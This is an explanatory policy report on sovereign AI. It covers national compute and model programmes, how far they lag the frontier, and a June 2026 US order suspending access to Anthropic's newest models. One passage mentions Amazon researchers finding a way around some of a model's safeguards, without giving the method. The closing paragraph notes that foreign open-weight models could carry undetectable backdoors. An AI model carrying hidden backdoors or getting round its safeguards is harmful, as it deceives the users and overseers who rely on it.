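# Sovereign AI: national compute programmes and the number of frontier developers

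## What is sovereign AI, and why do governments want it?

Sovereign AI is government-backed work to build or control AI computing, models or data within a country, for stated national reasons. The term covers projects as different as publicly funded supercomputers in Canada and a state-owned Saudi company that develops Arabic-language models. Nvidia, the American AI chip designer, did much to spread the term from late 2023. Dozens of governments now have a national strategy for sovereign AI, according to Chatham House, a London international affairs institute. The idea appeals most to middle powers, which are countries other than the United States and China with substantial economic or technical strength.

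### The basic terms

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Developers create the model through training, in which they run huge quantities of text and other data through it, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training happens in concentrated bursts, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

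Both need compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. How a country uses its compute also matters. In the shareholder letter that opens Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026), Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, wrote that inference, or running trained models, had overtaken training as the dominant workload. A government can therefore use a large national data centre entirely to run somebody else's model, without training any of its own.

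Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, is a middle option between training a model from scratch and renting a foreign service. It costs far less than training from scratch, but it requires access to an existing model. Governments are therefore very interested in open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run or modify them. A health ministry could download one, fine-tune it on local medical records and run it on servers in its own capital. No foreign company could then switch that copy off, though the ministry's work would not improve on what the world's best AI systems can do.

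The frontier is the highest level of general capability at any given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation whose models are at or near it. A fast follower stays a roughly constant time behind the frontier without trying to lead. Companies use the word "frontier" more loosely. Chatham House points out that Mistral, the main French developer, promotes itself as a frontier company while criticising what it calls a "religious" obsession with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human reasoning).

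### Control of what?

Definitions of "sovereign AI" vary. CSET presents two, from the World Economic Forum and IBM. The Forum's emphasises reducing reliance on foreign technology by developing domestic capabilities. IBM's emphasises control over one's AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and it applies to companies as well as countries. *What Is Sovereign AI?* (Lee, 2024), an Nvidia explainer, defines the term as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Chatham House defines it as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, which a country might have even if it rents much of what it uses from abroad.

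These definitions classify real cases differently. Suppose a country fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model in a domestic data centre with American chips. This seems to count as sovereign AI under Nvidia's definition, since the building, the data and the engineers are all local. Someone concerned about foreign reliance would be much less inclined to call it sovereign. Much of the disagreement is about which part of the system a state needs to control, and controlling one part often doesn't give it control of the next.

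A country can host AI hardware and still depend on foreign technology. The United Arab Emirates is to host a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi under the Stargate name, but the cluster is the first international deployment of an American company, OpenAI. Chinese firms make a similar offer. Zhipu AI markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" (an LLM is a large language model, the type behind chatbots), which combines Chinese models with hardware on the customer's own premises. CSET observes that the buyer remains dependent on Chinese technology. Even a state that owns its data centres outright usually fills them with chips designed by American firms and made in Taiwan or South Korea.

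*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), by two researchers at the consultancy Accenture, distinguishes data localisation from data sovereignty. A localisation law requires companies to store data inside the country, but a foreign firm may still manage and access it. Data sovereignty, in the paper's sense, means full legal and technical control over the data and the systems that store and process it.

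The difference between the two matters because a company can remain subject to its home country's laws when it operates abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel firms with headquarters in the United States to provide data they hold abroad. A US order can therefore cover data on a server in Montreal if an American company runs it. According to Chatham House, the Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that such foreign legal claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk.

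A country can also lose control of a model over time. Singh and Sengupta argue that updates, retraining on user feedback and links to outside services may gradually bring foreign dependence back into a system that began as domestic.

For these reasons most analysts treat AI sovereignty as a matter of degree. CSET's term is "partial sovereignty", and Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the United States and China. Singh and Sengupta put the idea into a formula:

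S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

Here D, C, M and N are a country's capacity in data, compute, models and norms (the fit with local languages and values), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1 and reflect how much the government cares about each. Spending raises capacity with diminishing returns. For data, D = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a is how effectively the country turns money into capacity. Models get an additional term, θDC, so money for models buys less control where either data or compute is lacking. The sensible policy is then to divide the budget so that the last dollar spent in each area adds the same amount to S.

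The planner in this model also chooses a level of openness to the rest of the world, O, between 0 and 1. The benefits of openness, g·ln(1 + kO), grow more slowly as O rises, while the risk from exposure, pO, grows at a constant rate. If α is the weight on sovereignty and λ the sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness is (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, provided that falls between 0 and 1. A government that puts more weight on sovereignty or is more sensitive to risk opens up less. It closes itself off completely only when, given these weights, even a little openness would bring more risk than benefit.

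This is a useful way to think about trade-offs, though the result depends heavily on the weights each government chooses. M measures control over a model, but no term measures how that model compares with the best in the world. That omission matters a good deal for the argument over sovereign AI, because a country could score close to 1 on all four counts with systems years behind the frontier.

### Nvidia's part in spreading the idea

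Nvidia had been helping governments with infrastructure and training since 2019 through a programme called AI Nations, but the slogan "sovereign AI" came later. Inquirer's *Sovereign AI* traces Huang's emphasis on it to an earnings call in November 2023. The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* says that he "began peddling a new idea" late that year. VentureBeat reported that Huang told investors early on that countries could not afford to export their knowledge and culture "for somebody else to then resell AI back to them". Nvidia was already describing the market as a "multi-billion dollar opportunity" over the next few years.

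Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the best-known statement of the case for sovereign AI at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. He told the audience that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, according to *NVIDIA CEO*, a post by Caulfield on the company's blog. When Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, asked what the leader of a developing nation should do, Huang advised building infrastructure and, first of all, turning the country's language and cultural data into its own large language model. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," he said. Al Olama replied that the UAE completely subscribed to the vision. On the same day, a subsidiary of Dubai's electricity and water authority announced an agreement to build a data centre with Nvidia.

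Huang's remark about cost is fair for a modest model in the national language, and fairer still for a fine-tuned one. It would be badly misleading about frontier models, since the Stargate project alone has a headline figure of $500 billion. His speech in Dubai did not distinguish modest models from frontier ones, so a listener could easily have concluded that a country can build a frontier model cheaply.

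The pitch had changed little by the summer of 2026. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, described a July framework with five elements:

- treating AI as an economic and security priority
- building a workforce with AI skills
- training models on local data
- supporting domestic AI businesses
- creating locally owned "AI factories", Nvidia's name for data centres that train and run AI

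Nvidia argued that systems hosted and operated within a country can be subject only to local law. Its examples were administrative. French finance officials use AI agents to search documents, which Nvidia says cut search times from two days to two minutes. Prosecutors in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul use AI to make justice records easier to search. These projects may be useful, but neither requires a country to have its own frontier model.

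Nvidia has a large commercial interest in sovereign AI. Huang reported in the *Annual Review* that the company's sovereign AI business "more than tripled to over $30 billion" in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, roughly a seventh of its $216 billion total revenue. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the customers behind the growth, according to New Kerala's *NVIDIA CEO*. Nvidia defines the category itself, and Huang's letter does not separate purchases by governments from purchases by private cloud firms working with them.

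Sovereign buyers also help Nvidia reassure investors who worry that it depends on a handful of giant cloud companies. In August, Nvidia's CFO, Kress, responded to talk of an AI bubble by pointing to a segment that includes sovereign programmes, regional cloud providers and ordinary businesses. Kress said this segment would represent roughly half of data centre sales (Estrada, 2026). Kress did not say how much of that half is sovereign.

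Nvidia's Dubai post was originally headlined "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". The version now on the company's site is headlined "Every Country Needs AI", and "sovereign AI" in the text has become "AI adapted for each country". The change may not mean much, since Nvidia used "sovereign AI" in its May 2026 letter to shareholders, and the term still appears in its post on the subject from its 2025 developer conference.

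Nvidia has a commercial interest in sovereign AI, which is a reason to check its argument. But there is some evidence that several governments wanted sovereign AI before Nvidia gave it a name and offered them a product to buy. Germany published a strategy calling for AI "made in Germany" in 2018, and Vietnam set out its national AI ambitions in 2021.

### Four motives

CSET sorts the motives for sovereign AI into three groups and Chatham House sorts them into six, but four reasons recur in governments' own statements: security, the economy, language and culture, and autonomy.

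In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the British government promised to innovate "at a wartime pace" and treated advanced AI as essential to future defence. Security is probably the strongest motive for seeking frontier AI, because a military does not want to be a generation behind. Even so, Chatham House judges a fully homegrown capability economically and practically unrealistic for the UK. British planners work with a mixture of public compute, private compute in the UK and compute abroad through foreign partners.

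The economic case varies by country. Japanese policy responds in part to "a sharp decline in the working population", which makes automation attractive. Vietnam aims to be among the top four countries in South-East Asia for AI research and applications by 2030. Growth may not require ownership, because most of the gain may come from using AI widely. CSET notes that for countries behind the frontier, rapid adoption can matter more than pursuing sovereignty.

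Governments also worry that foreign models may serve their citizens badly because they don't understand local languages and cultures well enough. AI Singapore, the national programme behind a family of South-East Asian models called SEA-LION, wants models that better understand "diverse contexts, languages and cultures". Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, a public–private project with Nvidia among the partners, has the slogan "built by Indonesians for Indonesians". Fine-tuning existing models can achieve much of this, so this motive for sovereign AI is the one least connected to frontier development. A government that wants AI to reflect national values may also want it to censor, and Chatham House warns that the same capabilities can help a state automate repression and surveillance.

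Autonomy is the broadest of the four and the one leaders express most forcefully. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called AI "a question of sovereignty and strategic self-determination", and he later remarked that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", according to Chatham House. South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist spoke of "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government. Such language reflects a fear that a supplier, or the supplier's government, could one day cut a country off. The loss of access to US models in June 2026 made that fear harder to dismiss.

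None of these motives strictly requires a state to build the most capable AI in the world. Chatham House reviewed national strategies and concluded that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, while middle powers mostly pick niches. Official rhetoric is sometimes more ambitious. Saudi Arabia wants to be a global leader in AI by 2030, and Israel aspires to be an AI superpower.

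Critics fear that public money will create more frontier developers, which would worsen race dynamics (the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work to get ahead or keep up) and make any agreement to slow or regulate AI harder to reach. Defenders reply that dependence on a few foreign firms and the governments with authority over them is the greater danger, and that domestic capacity makes states more resilient.

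## How close have national programmes come to the frontier?

No national programme outside the United States and China has produced a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Governments have mostly bought computing power, and one of the largest sites they have planned is intended for an American company.

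### What governments have paid for

The fullest count of projects is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in April and updated in August. It leaves out the United States and China. A project has to pass three tests to get in:

- A government supports it with both a formal document, such as a law or contract, and a real contribution, such as money, land or computing time.
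- The project has the explicit aim of treating domestic AI as a strategic asset.
- It involves a substantial investment in infrastructure, models or data. For projects with a published budget, this means at least $2 million of public money for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data.

CNAS deliberately set these floors low to avoid mistaking a country's lack of money for a lack of ambition. The number of projects is therefore a weak indicator of who might reach the frontier. A grant of about $4.2 million for servers at the University of Cape Town and a cloud system in Abu Dhabi with a budget in the billions each count as one project.

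CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries as of the August update, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 in the second half of 2025. Forty per cent of the countries have only one project. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that 59% of projects are for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data.

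Spending is much more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. Ten countries account for roughly 90% of the spending that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

CNAS warns that these totals mix announced roadmaps and signalled intentions with signed contracts and money already spent, and that its sources don't consistently distinguish between them. Individual figures can also be misleading. For the Abu Dhabi cloud, CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion for a system with "more than 4,000" Nvidia chips, or close to $900,000 per chip. That is far more than the hardware could plausibly cost, so the budget probably covers a good deal besides computing.

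### What is running and what is only promised

South Korea has made the most serious attempt to train large models from scratch. Its science ministry runs a contest in which groups of companies and universities build models, and it drops the weakest groups after each round. SK Telecom released its first entry, the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1, in December 2025. CNAS records that the company trained it for about 73 days on roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), starting with 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and ending with 1,536.

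These figures allow a rough estimate of the computation involved. A.X K1 has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only 33 billion of the parameters are active for any given token. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about ten times as many as the flagship model of a leading national programme used, though the flagship is nearly three years newer. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch estimates 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 250 times as many as the flagship, but labels this estimate speculative.

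The Korean models have grown since. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) compares the four entries for the second round, all of which have published weights. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 is the largest at 750 billion parameters, followed by SK Telecom's A.X K2 at 688 billion. Two smaller firms, Motif and Upstage, entered models with 314 billion and 250 billion parameters.

In August the ministry eliminated Motif. It also promised the three remaining teams more of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and said it was discussing a new kind of support for a top-tier model (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). The ministry plans to choose the final two teams at the end of 2026 (Herald Economy, 2026, *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’*). LG, at least, is openly aiming for the frontier. The co-head of its AI research arm said that small models alone would not close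 the gap with the global technology giants (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*).

France's best hope is Mistral, a private company rather than a state project. France's public machines are mainly for researchers. A recent extension to one of them, the Adastra supercomputer in Montpellier, cost €25 million and has 112 AI chips. The plans are far larger. In 2025 France and the UAE announced a joint campus of at least one gigawatt, at a cost of €30–50 billion. In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", for which it hopes to raise more than €30 billion (Loupia, 2026, *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*). These are still at the bidding stage. On 2 December eight European groups, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, pledged to speed up AI development in Europe (Euronews, 2026, *Eight European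 groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit*).

The UAE has both a domestic model programme and enormous computing sites, but the sites are mostly for other purposes. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trains the Falcon models from scratch. By late 2025 the most recent of them had used only about 256 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. The American company Oracle already runs the Abu Dhabi cloud, which mainly serves the emirate's government. The UAE and the United States have also agreed on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first big part is the Stargate cluster, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map*, an unsigned online tracker and not a strong source, gives 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts.

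Stargate UAE gives more compute to OpenAI, which is already at the frontier, so it doesn't increase the number of frontier developers. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms as the UAE's way of securing access to frontier AI. It cites a reported $148 billion of Emirati AI investment since the start of 2024, which includes money spent abroad.

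Saudi Arabia's main vehicle is Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply it with 18,000 chips. Headline figures for the kingdom reach $100 billion, and Sovereign Fields calls Saudi Arabia the largest sovereign AI investor in the world, but CNAS puts the UAE and Japan first. These rankings depend heavily on how much weight the compiler gives to announcements.

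India has 11 projects, more than any other country. By early 2026 the government's IndiaAI Mission had 38,000 AI chips in its computing facility, all from American suppliers, according to Joshi. According to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, the mission has a budget of about $1.1 billion and supports Sarvam, which has a 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages. Schools and health services already use Sarvam's technology, which lets some rural patients consult doctors over WhatsApp. Providing these services is a real achievement, but it's a different goal from matching the best American models.

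Japan is the hardest of the large spenders to assess. Sovereign Fields lists a 2026 fiscal-year AI budget of ¥1.23 trillion ($7.9 billion) for its economy ministry. This fits with Japan's high place in the CNAS ranking, but a budget shows only what the ministry may spend. CNAS gives India, South Korea, the UK and Taiwan, but not Japan, as examples of places with working programmes in compute, models and data.

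### How far behind the models are

By June 2026 CNAS had found 21 projects to train a national model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS concludes that all the resulting models are well short of the frontier. Roughly two in three have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. Even the largest Korean model has little more than a quarter of that number. Size is only a rough measure of capability, since data and training methods matter too.

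Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a better measure, because it combines many benchmarks into a single score. Chinese models, the closest followers, trailed American ones by an average of seven months in its data to the end of 2025, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI later found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The difference was 8 points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

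Mistral was further back when Epoch scored its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025. The model got 134.9, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, got about 147. Anthropic had reached Mistral's level by October 2024, so the lag was at least half a year. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was also ahead. The Mistral score is now a year and a half old, so it is weak evidence of where the company stands today. More recently, Leicht (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, counted Mistral among the companies that have failed to get "anything close to frontier parity" in the June essay *The Moonshot*.

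The latest Korean results come from the ministry's August evaluation. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reported that 25 of the 100 marks depended on benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international comparison of models. Motif scored highest on these with 11.9, and the four teams averaged 9.48. On a set of tests from a Korean government agency, the teams averaged 13.05 out of 15. They therefore earned a much smaller share of the marks on the international benchmarks than on the domestic ones. No American or Chinese model took part, so these marks don't show how many months the teams are behind the frontier.

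The ministry also eliminated Motif, the team with the best international score, although a ministry official said the team came close to the leading global companies on difficult coding and agent tasks. Experts and users awarded 60 of the 100 marks, judging things like development plans, economic impact and usefulness. Those are sensible criteria for a national AI programme, but a government that cared only about reaching the frontier would probably have kept Motif.

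### What a serious attempt would cost

Leicht estimates that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier developer. The largest items are:

- $275–300 billion for about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and the data centres to house them
- $80 billion to keep the public and the member states on side, for example through electricity subsidies
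- $65 billion for staff, including packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for each of about seven founders
- $25 billion to buy existing companies
- $25 billion to use existing supercomputers and rent chips until the new sites are ready

Energy and access to foreign AI agents add about another $16 billion. Leicht expects such a project to deploy a frontier model perhaps two years after launch if things go well, but doubts governments will ever agree to pay for it.

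Leicht says he is not an expert on chips and data centres and claims only that his estimate is the right order of magnitude. The $80 billion is a guess about politics rather than a cost of building AI, and a more efficient team might need fewer chips. But Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, put the growth in frontier costs at two to three and a half times a year. They conclude that most states can control how they run and govern AI but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

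Europe's newest project is far smaller. Seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), gives the starting budget as more than €1 billion. Private founders, including the chip designer AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. Participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running continuously, on public computers for five years.

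The 11,400 chips would be enough to repeat the main training run of A.X K1 at least 37 times a year, but they are less than half a per cent of the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan. At Leicht's prices of just under $100,000 per installed chip, they would cost about $1.1 billion. Adding the value of this public computing time to the €1 billion roughly doubles the size of the initiative, but still leaves it more than 200 times smaller than Leicht's project. Even if Leicht's estimate were ten times too high, the gap would be very large.

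| Project | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Falcon model as of late 2025 (UAE) | about 256 | complete |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | up to 1,536 | complete |
| Abu Dhabi cloud (UAE) | over 4,000 | running |
| European Future AI Initiative | equivalent of 11,400 | planned |
| Humain's deal with Nvidia (Saudi Arabia) | 18,000 | announced in 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 | running in early 2026 |
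| Leicht's frontier project | about 3 million | hypothetical |

The chips are of different generations, so the comparison is only approximate. Leicht's 3 million chips would need five to six gigawatts. The five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is the only site in a middle-power country near that scale, but its first major tenant is OpenAI. If investors provide the full €30 billion, the EU's gigafactories would come to about a tenth of Leicht's compute budget, spread over up to seven sites.

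The European initiative has a different aim from the one Leicht describes. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a lab for frontier models, due to open in the second quarter of 2027. The official announcement describes a non-profit lab for open science that will look "Beyond Large Language Models" and pursue research too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. The initiative is a bet that the next big advance will come from a new idea rather than more chips. It could succeed, and the sums involved are small enough that it may be worth trying. Leicht thinks such bets are unlikely to succeed, because an American company with far more compute would probably find any new approach first.

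### Old frontiers get cheaper

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls every year, even as the cost of reaching the frontier rises. According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek trained the March 2025 version of its V3 model with about a sixth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier, and V3 scored 136.5 on the index against GPT-4's 126. The computation needed for a GPT-4-level model therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.5 a year, and chips also became more efficient.

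A state with a modest budget can therefore build something as good as today's frontier if it waits. If today's frontier model costs F, the state has a budget of B, and the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of f each year, then the wait in years is:

W = ln(F/B) / ln f

A government that has 1% of what a frontier model costs would have to wait about five years to afford an equivalent model if the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, or two years if it fell by a factor of 10. The wait is likely to be longer than a simple comparison of training runs suggests, because the cost of a final run leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Leicht calls the famously low figures for Chinese models "wildly misleading" for this reason.

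Meanwhile, the frontier keeps moving. If its cost triples each year, a government with a fixed budget must wait longer for next year's frontier than for this year's, by about six months if f is 10 and by more than a year if f is 2.5. To be a fast follower, it would have to increase its budget as fast as frontier costs rise, which means at least doubling it every year on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. The calculation also assumes that f stays the same, but f could fall if leading companies keep their best models private, because followers learn a great deal from studying released models.

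A model behind the frontier can still be useful. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and it is well short of the frontier. The canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Llama Scout, made by the American company Meta.

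## Does domestic AI make a state less dependent on US firms?

Domestic AI can protect a state from losing a foreign AI service, but it usually leaves the state dependent on American chips. That dependence matters more if the state wants to sustain a frontier developer, because the US government can stop the steady supply of new chips such a developer needs. It matters less if the state only wants to keep using a model it has downloaded and stored, which it can do for years.

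### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model, including its own foreign employees.

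Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic thought this was greatly exaggerated. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws.

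On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos but not for Fable, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic then restored Mythos for some American organisations. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos for its international partners.

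Allied leaders reacted quickly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries should "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). Politicians as different as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for AI sovereignty (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). President Macron, one of the strongest advocates of sovereignty, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. But he also used that week's G7 summit to explore ways to regain access to American models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026).

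Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the episode turned a theoretical risk into a "demonstrated one". The United States had long restricted chip exports, but it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order took effect within hours. The government had published no criteria for it and at first made no exception for allies. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. Neither changing cloud provider nor having an ordinary service contract would have helped.

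The order's legal basis is uncertain. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued. But a lawsuit is a slow way for a government to regain a service it uses every day.

The practical damage was fairly modest. Users could switch to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's, so they lost only the difference between Fable and the next best model, and for less than three weeks. Washington did not set out to hurt its allies. Leicht calls their loss "collateral damage" from a domestic dispute, which means that good relations with Washington would not have prevented it.

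### The Galileo comparison

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and when it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. This possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because the models belong to private firms with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

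The comparison with satellite navigation helps explain why allies want their own AI, but it is weaker evidence that they can have it. The three rival navigation systems together cost tens of billions of dollars, while Leicht estimates that a single frontier AI developer would cost $500 billion. A working navigation system also stays useful for many years, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months.

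### How dependence moves

CNAS found that more than three-fifths of national infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies only shifts its exposure "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another".

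The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in the April edition of the index to 37% in data to June, but a project without a foreign partner can still depend on foreign hardware. For example, CNAS lists only Korean partners for SK Telecom's A.X K1, which the company trained on Nvidia chips. The 45% figure probably understates the reliance on American chips, since the chips used in some projects are undisclosed and several of Nvidia's main rivals are also American.

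However, these figures count all foreign links equally, and some are much easier to cut than others. As an American company, Oracle would have to obey an order from Washington to stop running Abu Dhabi's government cloud. Meta can't take back a copy of Llama that a ministry has already downloaded, although it can stop publishing new versions. Nvidia's chips fall somewhere in between, because those already in a country's data centre will keep working, but the country will eventually need more.

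Chips can also come with political conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for the framework behind its five-gigawatt campus. Japan's new national project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips to develop models for robots and industry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that relying on these chips leaves the project exposed to US jurisdiction, and warns that Washington could threaten to attach licence conditions to chips if middle powers build a joint alternative to American AI.

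### What each kind of control protects against

The cheapest useful protection is a domestic data centre with a stored open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus a few million for each model that a government fine-tunes. Such a data centre could run even the largest open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. About 20 Nvidia H200 chips, with 140 gigabytes of memory each, could hold one copy. Serving a whole government would take many more chips, but far fewer than training a frontier model.

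| What the state has | If Washington cuts off US AI services | If Washington stops chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Local data and an American AI service | AI stops | No immediate effect |
| A domestic data centre run by an American firm | AI could stop | AI keeps running, but capacity can't grow |
| Its own data centre with a stored open-weight model | AI keeps running | AI keeps running, but capacity can't grow |
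| A domestic frontier developer | AI keeps running | Existing models keep running, but the developer falls behind |

States can count less on access to new open-weight models than on the models they have already stored. China could restrict its companies' future releases, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own lawful copies rather than rely on downloading models later. The history of US encryption controls suggests that such copies would be hard to take away. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and it had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

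A domestic frontier model would protect a country against more, but the country would have to build it first. Leicht expects the US government to consider blocking chip sales to any project that openly aims to match American AI. The government could do so easily because the supply runs through one American firm, Nvidia, which would probably lobby against a ban. Leicht suggests that the countries involved could threaten to withhold things the American industry needs, such as advanced chipmaking machines and raw materials.

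That threat would work only if those countries could endure American retaliation in other areas. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on whether middle powers should build their own models, considers this difficult for any of them. A frontier project would therefore be most vulnerable to American pressure while it was trying to escape American control. A small data centre running a stored model would give Washington much less reason to interfere.

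### Is a weaker domestic model worth building?

*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for a domestic model that doesn't compete with the best American ones. Its author, who once worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, thinks middle powers should continue to import frontier AI but keep an "always-on fallback" in case they lose access.

Supporters of domestic AI argue first that the alternatives are unreliable. American companies already restrict who can use their riskiest models, and the US government has reportedly started to use access as a diplomatic tool. On a trip to Japan, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly told the Japanese government which of its banks would get Mythos. American open-weight models lag behind because companies don't want to give away something that competes with their paid products. Chinese ones could contain backdoors that researchers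 cannot yet reliably detect. A state-backed laboratory would give the country a model it could trust and more leverage in bargaining for access to better ones.

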